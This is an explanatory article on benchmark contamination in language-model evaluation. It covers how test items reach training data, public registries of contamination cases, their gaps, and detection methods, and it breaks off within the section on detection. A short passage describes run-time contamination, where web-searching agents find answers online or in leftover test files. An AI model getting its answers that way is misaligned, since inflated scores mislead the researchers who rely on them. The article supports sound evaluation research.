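# Registries, peer-review checks and published warnings for benchmark contamination in AI research

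## What benchmark contamination is and why researchers called for a public record of it

Benchmark contamination is the exposure of an AI model to a test's items, their answers or closely related material in a way that can raise the model's score on that test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The comparison assumes that the models have not been exposed to the items before. A model that has been exposed to them may answer from memory, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on new questions of the same kind. Contamination is one form of leakage, the broader machine-learning error of letting information about the test data or the outcome into training or modelling.

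Large language models made the problem common because developers train them on text from across the web, where researchers also publish benchmarks. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) argued in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, needed to do more than prevent future cases. They called for a public registry of known cases, with the evidence for each, and a way to mark published papers whose conclusions contamination had compromised.

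### Benchmarks and their splits

CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names in text, has the usual design of a benchmark in this field. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder explain in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* that a system must mark each name in news text as a person, an organisation, a location or "miscellaneous". The English text came from Reuters stories of 1996, and annotators at the University of Antwerp labelled the names by hand. The organisers divided the labelled text into three files, or splits. A system learns from the training split (14,987 sentences). Its builders adjust its settings on the development split (3,466 sentences) and then run it on the test split (3,684 sentences) for the final score. The development and test splits were kept separate so that nobody would tune a system to the test. Sixteen systems took part. Eleven of the teams also used outside material,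 such as lists of names, and the organisers were able to list in a table what each team had used.

No such table exists for most language models. A researcher usually takes a model that someone else has trained on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) and gives it the task with no labelled examples (zero-shot use) or with a handful in the prompt (few-shot use). If the developer keeps the training text secret, the researcher cannot check whether it included the test split.

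### How test items get into training data

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on a family of fully open language models, describes three ways benchmark items get into training data. Web pages quote them, developers build synthetic training text from benchmark problems, and public datasets sometimes include evaluation splits. The team searched its own training data for the benchmarks it reports results on and removed 88,625 documents, which contained 197,149 matches with benchmark items. About 85% of the matches came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In the worst-affected dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched, though the method cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

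Even a rate that low can matter, because a benchmark is so much smaller than a training corpus that a tiny fraction of the corpus can contain much of the test. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index over 46 terabytes of web text and looked up test items from 24 benchmarks, taking at most 1,000 from each. They called an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared somewhere in the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered web corpus, 27.7% of the MMLU questions were dirty. Among the dirty items, 82.6% appeared with the question and correct answer exactly as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared with the question but not the answer.

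Xu and colleagues traced examples to four causes:

- the benchmark's makers had taken the items from the web in the first place;
- other benchmarks or online quizzes had reused them;
- blogs and papers had quoted an item as an illustration;
- the item happened to coincide with text already online.

Benchmark publishers control only some of these. A benchmark that starts clean can also become contaminated later. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had no contaminated items in the older corpora, but 0.89% of its items were contaminated in a web crawl from January 2025. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) attributes this kind of increase to new benchmarks soon being copied into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, and notes that even benchmarks behind access controls may reach a training corpus indirectly.

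Exposure can also happen after the initial training. Sainz and colleagues point to fine-tuning, when developers train a model to follow instructions, often using text written by another model. If that other model was contaminated, the contamination may pass to the new one. They also note that after release, a company may retrain its model on what users type. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this last kind of exposure for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Of 212 papers that had evaluated the models behind ChatGPT, 90 had used the web interface, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on users' content. In those 90 papers, researchers had submitted about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI could have trained on these samples, but whether it did is unknown.

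In a newer form, run-time contamination, the model finds the answers during the test, either on the web or in files left in the test environment. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, therefore treat it as a property of a single run, which a benchmark's makers cannot rule out in advance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined web-searching agents on six medical benchmarks and estimated that it inflated scores by up to 4%.

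### Exposure and inflation

Researchers do not agree on what counts as "contamination". *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) found no unified definition in the literature, and it describes work that does not count overlap between training and test data as contamination unless the score improves. Evidence that a model saw the test material (exposure) does not prove that its score rose as a result (inflation). According to research the survey reviews, a model can memorise a test item without gaining from it, and the model's size, its learning rate and the point in training at which it saw the item all affect whether it exploits the item.

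### Three kinds of contamination

Sainz and colleagues sort cases by what the model saw.

Guideline contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the instructions written for a dataset's human annotators. These instructions are often public even when the dataset is not, as with ACE05, an information-extraction dataset that requires a paid licence. Detailed guidelines define the labels and give worked examples, so a model trained on them has an advantage in a zero-shot or few-shot test over one that was not.

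Raw text contamination means that the model was trained on a benchmark's underlying text as it was before anyone annotated it. Benchmarks built on Wikipedia are the standard case, since nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia. The harm depends on the task. For MultiCoNER 2, a name-recognition dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the page's links already mark where many of the names begin and end, so the raw text gives away part of the answer. The distinction also affects how to interpret contamination figures. The highest figure that Xu and colleagues report for DCLM-baseline, 40.1%, is for the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, where they searched for the passages that the questions are about. This is evidence that the corpus contains the passages, but it doesn't establish whether the corpus also contains the questions and answers.

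Annotation contamination means that a model has been exposed to a benchmark's labels, or answers. Sainz and colleagues consider an experiment completely invalid if the test labels were exposed. If only the training or development labels were exposed, the model can still be compared with other systems that learned from the same splits, but any claim of zero-shot or few-shot performance fails because the model had already been given labelled examples.

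OpenAI trained GPT-4 on benchmark data both by accident and on purpose. The company disclosed that it had mistakenly included parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, in the training data, and it did not evaluate GPT-4 on that benchmark. It had also deliberately included part of the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A GSM8K score for GPT-4 can therefore be legitimate, but it should not be compared with other models' scores as if it were a zero-shot result.

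The rule on test labels applies regardless of how much the score rose or how many items were exposed, although Xu and colleagues found exposure rates ranging from zero to two-fifths of a benchmark. The rule is this strict because once the answers may be in the model's memory, the experiment can no longer separate recall from ability, which was its purpose. To judge whether a particular conclusion still holds, a reader also needs an estimate of how much the score was inflated.

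### Two harms

The first harm Sainz and colleagues name is a wrong ranking. A contaminated model scores too high, so people prefer it to models that are as good or better.

The second harm affects papers that use a language model to test a hypothesis about a task, for instance that a system can recognise names well without any labelled examples. If the model had already seen the labelled examples, the paper may report a false hypothesis as confirmed and lead others to discard a true one. Sainz and colleagues consider this the more serious problem and make it their main concern. Even careful researchers can make this error, because they have no way to check what a closed model was trained on. It is also harder to undo than a wrong ranking, which developers can rerun on new questions and which soon goes out of date anyway. A paper stays in the literature, and later work builds on it.

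### The CoNLL-2003 case

The example behind the argument first appeared in *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, a blog post published about six months after ChatGPT's public release. Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked ChatGPT to generate the first instances of the CoNLL-2003 training split. It returned the opening sentence, "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", and the lines after it, with every label correct. They reported that it could also reproduce the development and test splits, including annotators' mistakes such as labelling China as a person. These mistakes suggest memorization, because a model predicting the labels from the text would be unlikely to repeat them.

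The blog post lists three papers that had tested ChatGPT or Codex, another closed OpenAI model, on the same dataset as zero-shot or few-shot extractors of names and other information. One of them, *CodeIE*, had been accepted at ACL 2023, a leading conference in the field. The later position paper adds a fourth and states that the evidence "casts doubts on the conclusions of those papers".

How much doubt this casts on *CodeIE*'s results depends on which split the models had seen, and the printed evidence supports less than was claimed. The examples in the position paper show ChatGPT, the open coding model WizardCoder and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot producing only the first lines of the training split. *CodeIE* used GPT-3 and Codex, which are not among the models shown, although Copilot originally ran on a version of Codex. Under the position paper's rule, exposure to the training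 split is enough to undermine a zero-shot or few-shot claim, and those were the claims at issue. The stronger verdict, that the experiments were worthless, rests on the blog post's statement about the test split.

The case also does not show how far the scores were inflated. *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (2023), which was not among the papers named, reported that ChatGPT did worse on CoNLL-2003 than earlier systems trained specifically for the task. So a model could apparently recite parts of the dataset and still label names rather poorly. Sainz and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT's published score had risen by almost 9 points on a 100-point scale between papers from February and May 2023, and they could not explain why. Further contamination, an improved model or a different prompt might account for the rise.

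The dataset also illustrates the two kinds of evidence for contamination. Data-based evidence comes from searching the training corpus for benchmark text. The same researchers searched BLOOM's training corpus, which is open to search, and found only the first sentence of CoNLL-2003 and its labels. Model-based evidence comes from a model's outputs or probabilities, without access to its training data, and was the only kind available for ChatGPT. Researchers can see what a corpus contains by searching it, but they have to infer it from a model's recitation. Sainz and colleagues leave open whether a model that fails to recite a benchmark can be presumed uncontaminated.

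### The call for a record

The blog post had proposed a blunt remedy: researchers should stop using models with undocumented training data in scientific papers until someone proved them uncontaminated, and conference committees should be wary of accepting such papers. In 2023 that would have ruled out the most capable models. The position paper also considers giving up every dataset whose test labels are public, and sets the idea aside because too few tasks would have a benchmark left. Its own proposal accepts that contamination will occur and asks the field to document it. The call has four parts:

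1. Develop automatic or semi-automatic measures to detect when a model has been exposed to benchmark data.
2. Build a registry of contamination cases that includes the evidence for each, a proposal that several public databases have since taken up.
3. Encourage authors to use these tools, so that their experiments avoid contamination as far as possible.
4. Address contamination in peer review, and find ways to flag papers already published.

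Researchers called for a shared registry partly because the existing evidence was scattered. Developers had done most of the known analyses themselves and reported them in the appendices of their technical papers. Other findings circulated informally, such as Horace He's report on Twitter in March 2023 that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. A researcher choosing a benchmark for a particular model had no single place to look up either kind of report. A registry entry naming the model, the benchmark and the evidence would let authors check for reported contamination before running an experiment, and let reviewers check before accepting a paper.

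Sainz and colleagues want each flag on a published paper to give the evidence of contamination and explain how it affects the paper's conclusions. A registry can supply the evidence, but the explanation requires someone to judge how much contamination inflated the results of each paper, and in the CoNLL-2003 case nobody had the measurements to do this. The researchers want conferences to devise the flags, but they don't specify who would decide disputed cases or how a paper's authors could reply, and they describe their proposals as early-stage.

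## How public databases of contamination cases work

Several groups have built databases of the kind Sainz and colleagues called for in a 2023 position paper. The CONDA Workshop's *Data-Contamination-Database* is the closest to their proposal. It is a public table in which each row names a benchmark, a model or training corpus, and the evidence that the benchmark is or isn't in it. CONDA, the Workshop on Data Contamination, took place in August 2024, and four of its seven organisers had co-written the position paper. Other databases use the same terms for different things, such as test items that researchers typed into ChatGPT or papers with faulty results, so what an entry proves depends on the database.

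### One entry, from submission to admission

The CONDA Workshop gathered its entries through a shared task, in which a workshop invites anyone to work on a common problem. Each submission had to name a benchmark and a corpus or model, and give some evidence. Contributors could also report that a pair was uncontaminated. They submitted reports as pull requests (proposed changes to a shared file) on Hugging Face, a site where researchers publish models and datasets. Every pull request opens a public thread, where the organisers can question the evidence and ask for corrections before they accept, or "merge", the change. The organisers promised contributors co-authorship of a paper summarising the results.

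One submission that went through all these steps is *add flores contamination in xP3*, by davidstap, the username of David Stap of the University of Amsterdam. FLORES-200 is a test of machine translation covering about 200 languages. xP3 is a collection of tasks in 46 languages, which its makers used to train two families of models, BLOOMZ and mT0, to follow instructions. The finished report came to this:

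| Field | What the entry records |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | FLORES-200 |
| Contaminated corpus | xP3 |
| Contaminated models | Six BLOOMZ models and five mT0 models, all trained on xP3 |
| Percentage per split | 100% of the development split |
| Type of method | Data-based: manual inspection of the corpus files |
| Reference | The paper that introduced xP3, and a later one that pointed out the overlap |
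| Pull request | Number 20 |

The percentage took some work to establish because the xP3 paper mentioned FLORES-200 without making clear which split it had used. FLORES-200 has two public splits, "dev" with 997 sentences and "devtest" with 1,012, and a third that its makers keep secret. Stap opened the data files, saw that the FLORES files all had 997 lines, and concluded that they held the dev split.

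Oscar Sainz, who reviewed the request for the workshop, wrote that he was not very familiar with the dataset. He thought FLORES-200 was a training set that contained part of an older test, FLORES-101. Stap explained that FLORES-101 is a subset of FLORES-200 and that both exist for evaluation. Sainz then agreed to record 100% of the dev split as contaminated for both the corpus and the models, asked for the pull request's number, made small changes for consistency and merged the entry. Without this exchange, the database might have listed the wrong version of the benchmark. But the correction came from the contributor, and a reviewer who doesn't know a benchmark would have trouble catching a contributor's mistake.

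The split matters when interpreting this entry because, as Stap notes, translation papers usually report scores on devtest, which was not in xP3. BLOOMZ was therefore not trained on the sentences used for its devtest scores, though a careless reader could take "FLORES, 100%" to mean that it was. The entry shows that the model was exposed to benchmark data but does not estimate any resulting inflation in its scores.

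### What the organisers let in and what they kept out

Reviewers did not examine every submission this closely. In *Added Contamination Info on Old Models*, AmeyaPrabhu reported on 29 benchmarks and five older models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's FLAN, GLaM, PaLM and PaLM 2. The evidence came from the model developers' own papers. For GPT-3, FLAN and GLaM, it consisted of 13-gram overlaps, which are runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. For PaLM and PaLM 2, it consisted of 15-gram overlaps. Because there were so many entries, Prabhu asked Sainz to check that nothing looked "obviously off". Sainz fixed some stray semicolons in the file and merged the request. Nobody in the thread discussed the evidence or whether 13-gram and 15-gram figures should be in the same column.

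Contributors had less information about closed models. Stap's *Likely FLORES contamination for Claude 3 Opus* leaves the form's field for a contaminated corpus empty and lists the split as "Unclear" because Anthropic has not published the model's training data. It relies on a 2024 paper by Maxim Enis and Mark Hopkins, who tested Claude, Google's translation system and the open translation model NLLB on FLORES and on new text from BBC News. For translation into English, the gap between Google and NLLB was about the same on both datasets, but Claude did noticeably better on FLORES than its BBC results would suggest. Enis and Hopkins estimated that FLORES overstated Claude's performance by 1–2 percentage points.

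In the xP3 case, Stap could say exactly what the models had been exposed to, but not how it affected their scores. For Claude, there is an estimate of the effect, but the exposure is inferred. This inference assumes that an uncontaminated Claude would have performed equally well relative to the other systems on both kinds of text, which might not hold if Claude is weaker on news.

CONDA's organisers require some sign that a benchmark reached the training data, and an opportunity for it to do so is not enough. In the thread *Should indirect data leakages be included in the Data Contamination Database?*, bpHigh asked about benchmark data that researchers had submitted to ChatGPT, since OpenAI's terms allowed the company to train on it. Sainz replied that the organisers had decided that the presence of data on OpenAI's servers was "not proof enough", because the company might not have used it.

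In their 2024 write-up, the organisers counted 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 42 sources (corpora and models) and 91 benchmark datasets, though in the abstract they call the 91 "sources". They reported 432 contamination events (317 for test splits, 95 for development splits and 20 for training splits) and 144 findings of no contamination. These add up to 576, ten more than the number of entries, possibly because one entry can cover several splits.

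The ratio of 432 to 144 is not a contamination rate, because contributors chose which cases to report, and many of them worked from papers about contamination. The Hugging Face profile page of the organiser, Oscar Sainz, lists 19 threads from the database, and 11 of their titles refer to the paper or technical report behind the submission. The entries are also not independent of one another. Stap marked one corpus and eleven models as contaminated after a single inspection of xP3. This is correct, since all eleven models were trained on xP3, but the entries reflect only one finding.

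### The LM Contamination Index

Prabhu had found the papers for the bulk submission in an older database, HiTZ's *LM Contamination Index*. HiTZ is a language technology centre in the Basque Country, and the people behind the index are largely those who wrote the position paper. They compile it by hand from published papers and from reports that users send in. Where CONDA asks for a percentage, the index gives each pair of dataset and model a label:

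- "Contaminated" means that someone found the dataset in the training data, or that a model trained on the data can generate examples from it.
- "Suspicious" means that the model knows some detail of the dataset or its structure, without clear evidence that it has seen the examples.
- "Clean" means that a check turned up neither evidence nor signs of contamination.
- No label means that nobody has run a check.

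A separate mark, "N/A", covers splits that are not public.

The blank cells are useful because in a database that lists only known cases, a reader who finds no entry for a model cannot tell whether it passed a check or never had one. The "suspicious" label also covers cases like Claude 3 Opus. The CONDA form has no intermediate category, so the doubt about that model ended up in the title of the submission.

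However, a "clean" entry in the *LM Contamination Index* does not prove that a model never trained on the benchmark. For closed models, the index relies on prompting the model to recite a dataset. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some companies filter their models' output to block passages copied from the training data, and that a model can gain from training on test items without memorising them well enough to repeat them. In the index's repository, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) warn that it is incomplete and ask researchers to run a small contamination experiment of their own. A researcher who follows this advice can use the index to rule out some benchmarks but still has to test the rest.

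### Leak-LLM and the review behind it

The Leak-LLM project, the public companion to *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, records the cases that CONDA did not accept. In that review, Balloccu and colleagues counted the benchmark samples that researchers had typed into ChatGPT. They adapted their procedure from systematic reviews in medicine and searched for papers published between late November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and early October 2023. They found 255 papers and excluded 43 that tested ChatGPT only minimally or not at all. From the rest, they recorded the dataset, the split and the number of samples, but only for data sent through the web interface, because OpenAI said in its policy that it did not train on data sent through the API.

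The reviewers' total of 4.7 million samples depends on several assumptions. If a paper did not mention sampling, they assumed that its authors had submitted the whole dataset. If several papers used the same dataset, which happened 18 times, the reviewers assumed that the largest submission contained all the smaller ones. They found no sign that any of the researchers had opted out of letting their data be used for training. The total leaves out unpublished experiments and data sent through the API before March 2023, when OpenAI's policy still allowed training on it.

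Leak-LLM records leaks by dataset, and the reviewers graded each dataset by how much of it researchers had submitted. They rated the leak as high (over 95%) for 142 datasets, low (under 5%) for 66, and in between for 57. These figures add up to 265, two more than the review's total of 263 datasets, but the difference is too small to change the overall pattern. More seriously, 93.8% of the samples came from datasets that the papers had treated as a whole, with no named split. Only 5.6% came from splits that the papers identified as test or development data, so describing the total as "4.7 million leaked test questions" would be wrong.

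Some submissions included the correct answers, either as examples in the prompt or because researchers had asked ChatGPT to grade other systems' output against them. Balloccu and colleagues call this the worst case. They also argue that, even without answers, test items entered with instructions could be more useful for training than the same text on a web page, and harder for OpenAI to filter out. This evidence shows only that OpenAI could have trained on the data. The reviewers describe the list as a guide to "which datasets are worthy of further investigation", and CONDA's organisers were right to keep it separate from cases where someone had found the data in a corpus or a model.

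### The Infini-gram mini bulletin

A database can also be built without human reports. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes a bulletin with the results of automatic searches for 24 benchmarks in open text corpora. It uses a search index by Xu and colleagues that takes up 44% as much space as the text it covers. Earlier systems for exact search needed between about 2 and 29 times the size of the text. Search time depends on the length of the phrase and the number of pieces the corpus is split into, and the software doesn't have to read through the corpus. This makes it practical to recheck every benchmark whenever a new web crawl comes out.

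The bulletin uses the same measure as the paper, the share of an item's 50-character stretches that appear in the corpus. The software labels an item "dirty" at 80% or more, "clean" below 20%, and "suspicious" in between. The bulletin gives only the percentage of dirty items, so an item at 75% does not raise the published rate.

Anyone can add a benchmark by uploading a file or naming a dataset on Hugging Face. The contributor states which split to use and which field to search, normally the question or, for reading tests, the passage. The system puts the benchmark in a queue and posts the result in a community section. It applies the same measure to every submission, whereas a contributor to CONDA has to persuade an organiser. Xu and colleagues found that 1–3% of the items flagged as contaminated were false matches, mostly very short questions. The search also misses copies that differ even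 slightly from the original, such as in capitalisation.

The rates on the bulletin can change sharply from one crawl to the next. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Infini-gram mini gives 0.7% in the April 2025 web crawl, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. MGSM, a multilingual version of the same problems, went from 0.8% to 72.8% and back to 6.0%. A single page that reprints the test would be enough to cause such a jump, because the software checks only whether a stretch of text appears at least once. The rate for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, was 40% (12 problems) in both April and May.

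These figures describe corpora, and the bulletin lists no models. A developer that used the May crawl may have trained on most of GSM8K, or may have removed it first, as the K2 team did with the matches it found in its own data. A reader has to know what a particular model was trained on before applying a corpus rate to it.

### A running list of affected papers

None of these databases counts the research that contamination has damaged. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list kept by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, comes closer, but it covers leakage in general and includes little about language models that memorised a benchmark. It lists reviews that found leakage in fields where scientists use machine learning to support a scientific claim. The 41 reviews, from 30 fields, together identify 648 affected papers. The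 most common faults are basic ones, such as having no separate test set or using the test data to choose a model's input variables.

The databases also count different things. An entry in CONDA or the LM Contamination Index records that a model or corpus has been exposed to a benchmark, and any number of papers, including none, may have relied on that pair. An entry in the Princeton list records that a reviewer read a set of papers and found faults in a given number of them. Comparing 648 with 566 would therefore not show which problem is bigger.

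The total of 648 is the sum of the figures for each review, so a paper found faulty in two reviews would be counted twice. One review of studies that predict court decisions and other legal outcomes accounts for 156 papers, nearly a quarter of the total. Several reviews examined only one paper. The list gives the number of faulty papers in each review but doesn't name them, so a reader who wants to know whether a particular paper is affected has to check the review itself.

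Kapoor and Narayanan looked more closely at one field, civil war prediction. They examined 12 papers and found leakage in four, all four of which had claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. When they corrected the errors and reran the analyses, the advantage of the complex models largely disappeared. According to Princeton University's page, a reproducibility failure does not by itself make a claim wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan could go beyond a warning about the civil war papers because they had the data and code to redo the work. Doing the same for a contaminated closed model would require a version that had never been exposed to the benchmark, and usually no such version exists.

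### How current the databases are

Every submission to CONDA opens a new thread, so the number of threads shows whether anyone is still contributing. The page for davidstap's *test*, an empty trial request, showed 29 threads in July 2024. The CONDA Workshop's file list showed the same number in October 2025, and its latest change was more than a year old. It seems nobody submitted a case in those fifteen months. The workshop has not become a regular event either. In March 2026, the page *Data Contamination Workshop (CONDA)* in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, listed only the 2024 edition.

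Outside contributions to the LM Contamination Index stopped earlier. In February 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / hitz-zentroa/lm-contamination issues and pull requests*, a record of activity on the index's repository, listed eight items, all more than a year old. The last was a correction to the wording of the introductory page. Maintainers can edit a repository without opening a request, so the table itself may still have been changing.

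| Database | Latest dated material | 2025 and 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| CONDA database | Last submission by July 2024 | None by October 2025 |
| LM Contamination Index | Last request before February 2024 | None among the recorded requests |
| Leak-LLM | Papers up to early October 2023 | None in the review, which covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Infini-gram mini bulletin | Web crawl from June 2025 | Lists corpora only |
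| Princeton list | Table updated in May 2024 | Lists reviews of papers only |

The databases therefore mostly cover models from 2020 to early 2024. Researchers checking whether a model from 2025 or 2026 has been exposed to a benchmark will find no dated entry for it in any of the five. The bulletin helps indirectly by showing which benchmarks were on the open web by mid-2025, when developers may have been collecting text for later models.

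### Why the gaps remain

The simplest reason these databases fall out of date is that volunteers maintain them. CONDA's contributors earned co-authorship of a single paper. The CONDA Workshop set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for that paper, and submissions stopped at about that time. Even before then, few people did the work. Prabhu had opened five of the 19 threads on Hugging Face's list of Sainz's activity. When Sainz and colleagues started the LM Contamination Index, they called the number of datasets and models "daunting" and asked for a community effort to cover them. Automation reduces the labour, but somebody must still index each new crawl for the Infini-gram mini bulletin, and the latest crawl it covers is from June 2025.

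Secrecy about training data makes each case harder to document. Stap could settle the xP3 question by opening files that anyone can download. The bulk submission on GPT-3 and the PaLM models was possible only because their developers had searched their own training data and published the overlaps. When a developer publishes neither the data nor such an analysis, contributors must rely on indirect tests of the model, which take more effort and give less certain answers. Coverage is therefore likely to be least complete for closed models.

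A third difficulty is that the evidence has no common measure. The 100% for FLORES in xP3 is the proportion of a split that was in the corpus. The bulletin's 74.2% for GSM8K is the proportion of questions with at least four-fifths of their text somewhere in a web crawl. Leak-LLM's percentages refer to data that researchers sent to a company, and the 1–2 points for Claude 3 Opus are an estimate of how much a score was inflated. Even within CONDA, some figures come from 13-gram matching and others from 15-gram matching. A user can't rank models by these numbers, or set one threshold for discarding scores, without checking the method behind each entry. The methods also differ in how often they are wrong.

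For Sainz and colleagues, the most important purpose was to find published conclusions that contamination had undermined, but CONDA's form has no field for papers that relied on a contaminated score. Its reference field is for the paper that reports the contamination or describes how to detect it. Stap's entry, for example, cites the paper that introduced xP3 and the one that noticed FLORES in it, but not the studies that later tested BLOOMZ or mT0 on FLORES. To find the affected conclusions, someone would have to search the literature for eleven models, establish which split each study had used, and judge whether its conclusion depended on the result.

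## What evidence justifies recording a case

Evidence for an entry can come from a search of the training data, text that a model recites, the probabilities it assigns to a text, or its scores. The first three are evidence that the model was exposed to the benchmark, but only score comparisons can provide evidence that its scores are inflated. All of these methods produce errors, and their error rates determine what a registry or journal editor can conclude from them.

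### Matching text in the training data

The 13-gram rule comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers had tried to remove benchmark text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they set aside every test item that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, then compared the model's score on the remaining "clean" items with its score on the whole benchmark.

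The researchers designed the 13-gram rule to flag too much rather than too little, and it flagged over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. In every overlap they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. A 13-gram match therefore shows only that some text is shared, and someone has to check whether that text reveals any answers.

For GPT-4, OpenAI matched characters instead. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company removed spaces and symbols from the test items and the training data, then picked three random 50-character stretches from each item. An item counted as contaminated if any stretch appeared in the training data. The search covered only the question or passage, not the answer.

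The results show that an exposure figure is a poor measure of inflation. For the LSAT, the American law school admission test, 39% of the multiple-choice questions matched. GPT-4 answered 64% of those correctly, compared with 84% of the others. On the multiple-choice part of an English literature exam, it answered 76% of the matched questions correctly and 60% of the others, but only ten questions had no match. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty, so comparing them gives only a rough indication of inflation.

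Other researchers calculate an overlap percentage for each item, as Xu and colleagues do with their 50-character stretches. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use 13-grams and treat a text as unseen only if its overlap is below 20%. The choice of rule can change whether an item is flagged. A 100-word question contains 88 runs of 13 words. If just one of them occurs in the corpus, the GPT-3 rule flags the question, but its overlap is only 1.1%, so it passes as unseen under the 20% threshold. An entry that gives a percentage should therefore state the unit, the threshold, and whether the figure is a share of an item's text or of the benchmark's items.

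Paraphrases escape these searches because a match requires an unbroken run of identical text. Changing every thirteenth word of a question removes all its 13-gram matches and may leave its meaning intact. A translation shares almost no text with the original. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that also accepts stretches of similar wording. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 test items, and the softer search flagged 36 more. Other methods compare numerical representations of meaning, or ask a language model whether two texts are the same problem. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues note in *How Much are LLMs Contaminated?* (2024) that such methods handle rewording better, but that it is hard to choose how similar two texts must be to count as a match.

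If a search of a corpus finds a benchmark question together with its answer, a registry can record that corpus as contaminated. Recording a model as exposed also requires evidence of what the developer used for training, which outsiders can seldom get. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none of the developers had disclosed their training data.

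### Reciting test items

When the training data is secret, a common test is to give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it produces the rest word for word. A model can sometimes pass without having memorised the item, because the ending is easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens, using seven open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition. The 2026 problems appeared after all seven models, so none of them could have memorised those problems.

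When given 40% or 60% of a problem, no model completed it exactly. When given 80%, models did so in 8.6% of cases, and in 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after 80% of the text. A looser criterion, which accepts close resemblance, gave false alarms even at 60%.

Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of each problem, using only problems with at least 15 words left to complete, and running the same problems through models from other families. If unrelated models can also complete a problem, its ending was probably predictable. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this comparison reduced the share of problems flagged for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5 group, at most 1.6% of problems remained flagged.

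If a model can complete a long passage of a benchmark exactly and unrelated models cannot, that is good evidence that the model was exposed to the benchmark. The evidence is stronger if the completion includes mistakes peculiar to the dataset, as Sainz and colleagues reported for CoNLL-2003. Such a completion does not show how the text reached the model or whether it raised the model's score.

The test also misses cases of contamination. Fu and colleagues cite research showing that a model usually has to be trained on a text repeatedly before it can recite it, and that larger models recite more. Anand found a possible missed case in two DeepSeek models built on Qwen2.5-Math. Earlier research had found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each. The DeepSeek model built on that version completed 2.6%.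 It may still benefit from what Qwen2.5-Math learned, though nobody has shown that it does.

### Signals in a model's probabilities

Membership inference looks for subtler signs that a model trained on a text. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and many methods rely on the assumption that these probabilities are higher for text in its training data. Researchers usually report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher as a suspected training text than a randomly chosen text from outside it. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

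Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detection and identified eight assumptions behind the methods. They concluded from earlier research and their own experiments that six of the eight can fail. They tested three of the assumptions themselves, and the methods performed close to guessing on data from the models' initial training. The methods did far better on some fine-tuning data, with an AUC as high as 0.99. When the seen and unseen texts came from different subject areas, the scores mostly reflected the difference in subject.

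Newer methods have improved on this only modestly. Shi and colleagues tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, a model with fully public training data, after closely matching the seen and unseen texts. The best method reached an average AUC of 0.68.

The first Poisoned Chalice competition, held in 2026, asked teams to identify which files of computer code a model had trained on. The organisers removed files that a simple word-counting program could classify correctly (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026, *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*). They then ran the two submitted methods and three standard ones on new files, including files for a model the teams had not worked with. The winner, SERSEM, reached an AUC of 0.773 on the known model and 0.753 on the new one. The other methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61. SERSEM reads the model's internal activations, so outsiders cannot use it on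 a closed model.

An AUC of 0.77 is too low to support an accusation about a single file. Katzy and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to be almost certain must set a strict threshold and keep only a small fraction of the files the method scores as suspicious.

Testing a whole benchmark at once should be easier, because weak signals from many items add up. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir et al., 2026) introduced CoDeC, which puts one item from a dataset in front of another and checks whether the model becomes less confident about the second. The extra item usually raises the model's confidence on an unfamiliar dataset but can lower it on a memorised one. CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%.

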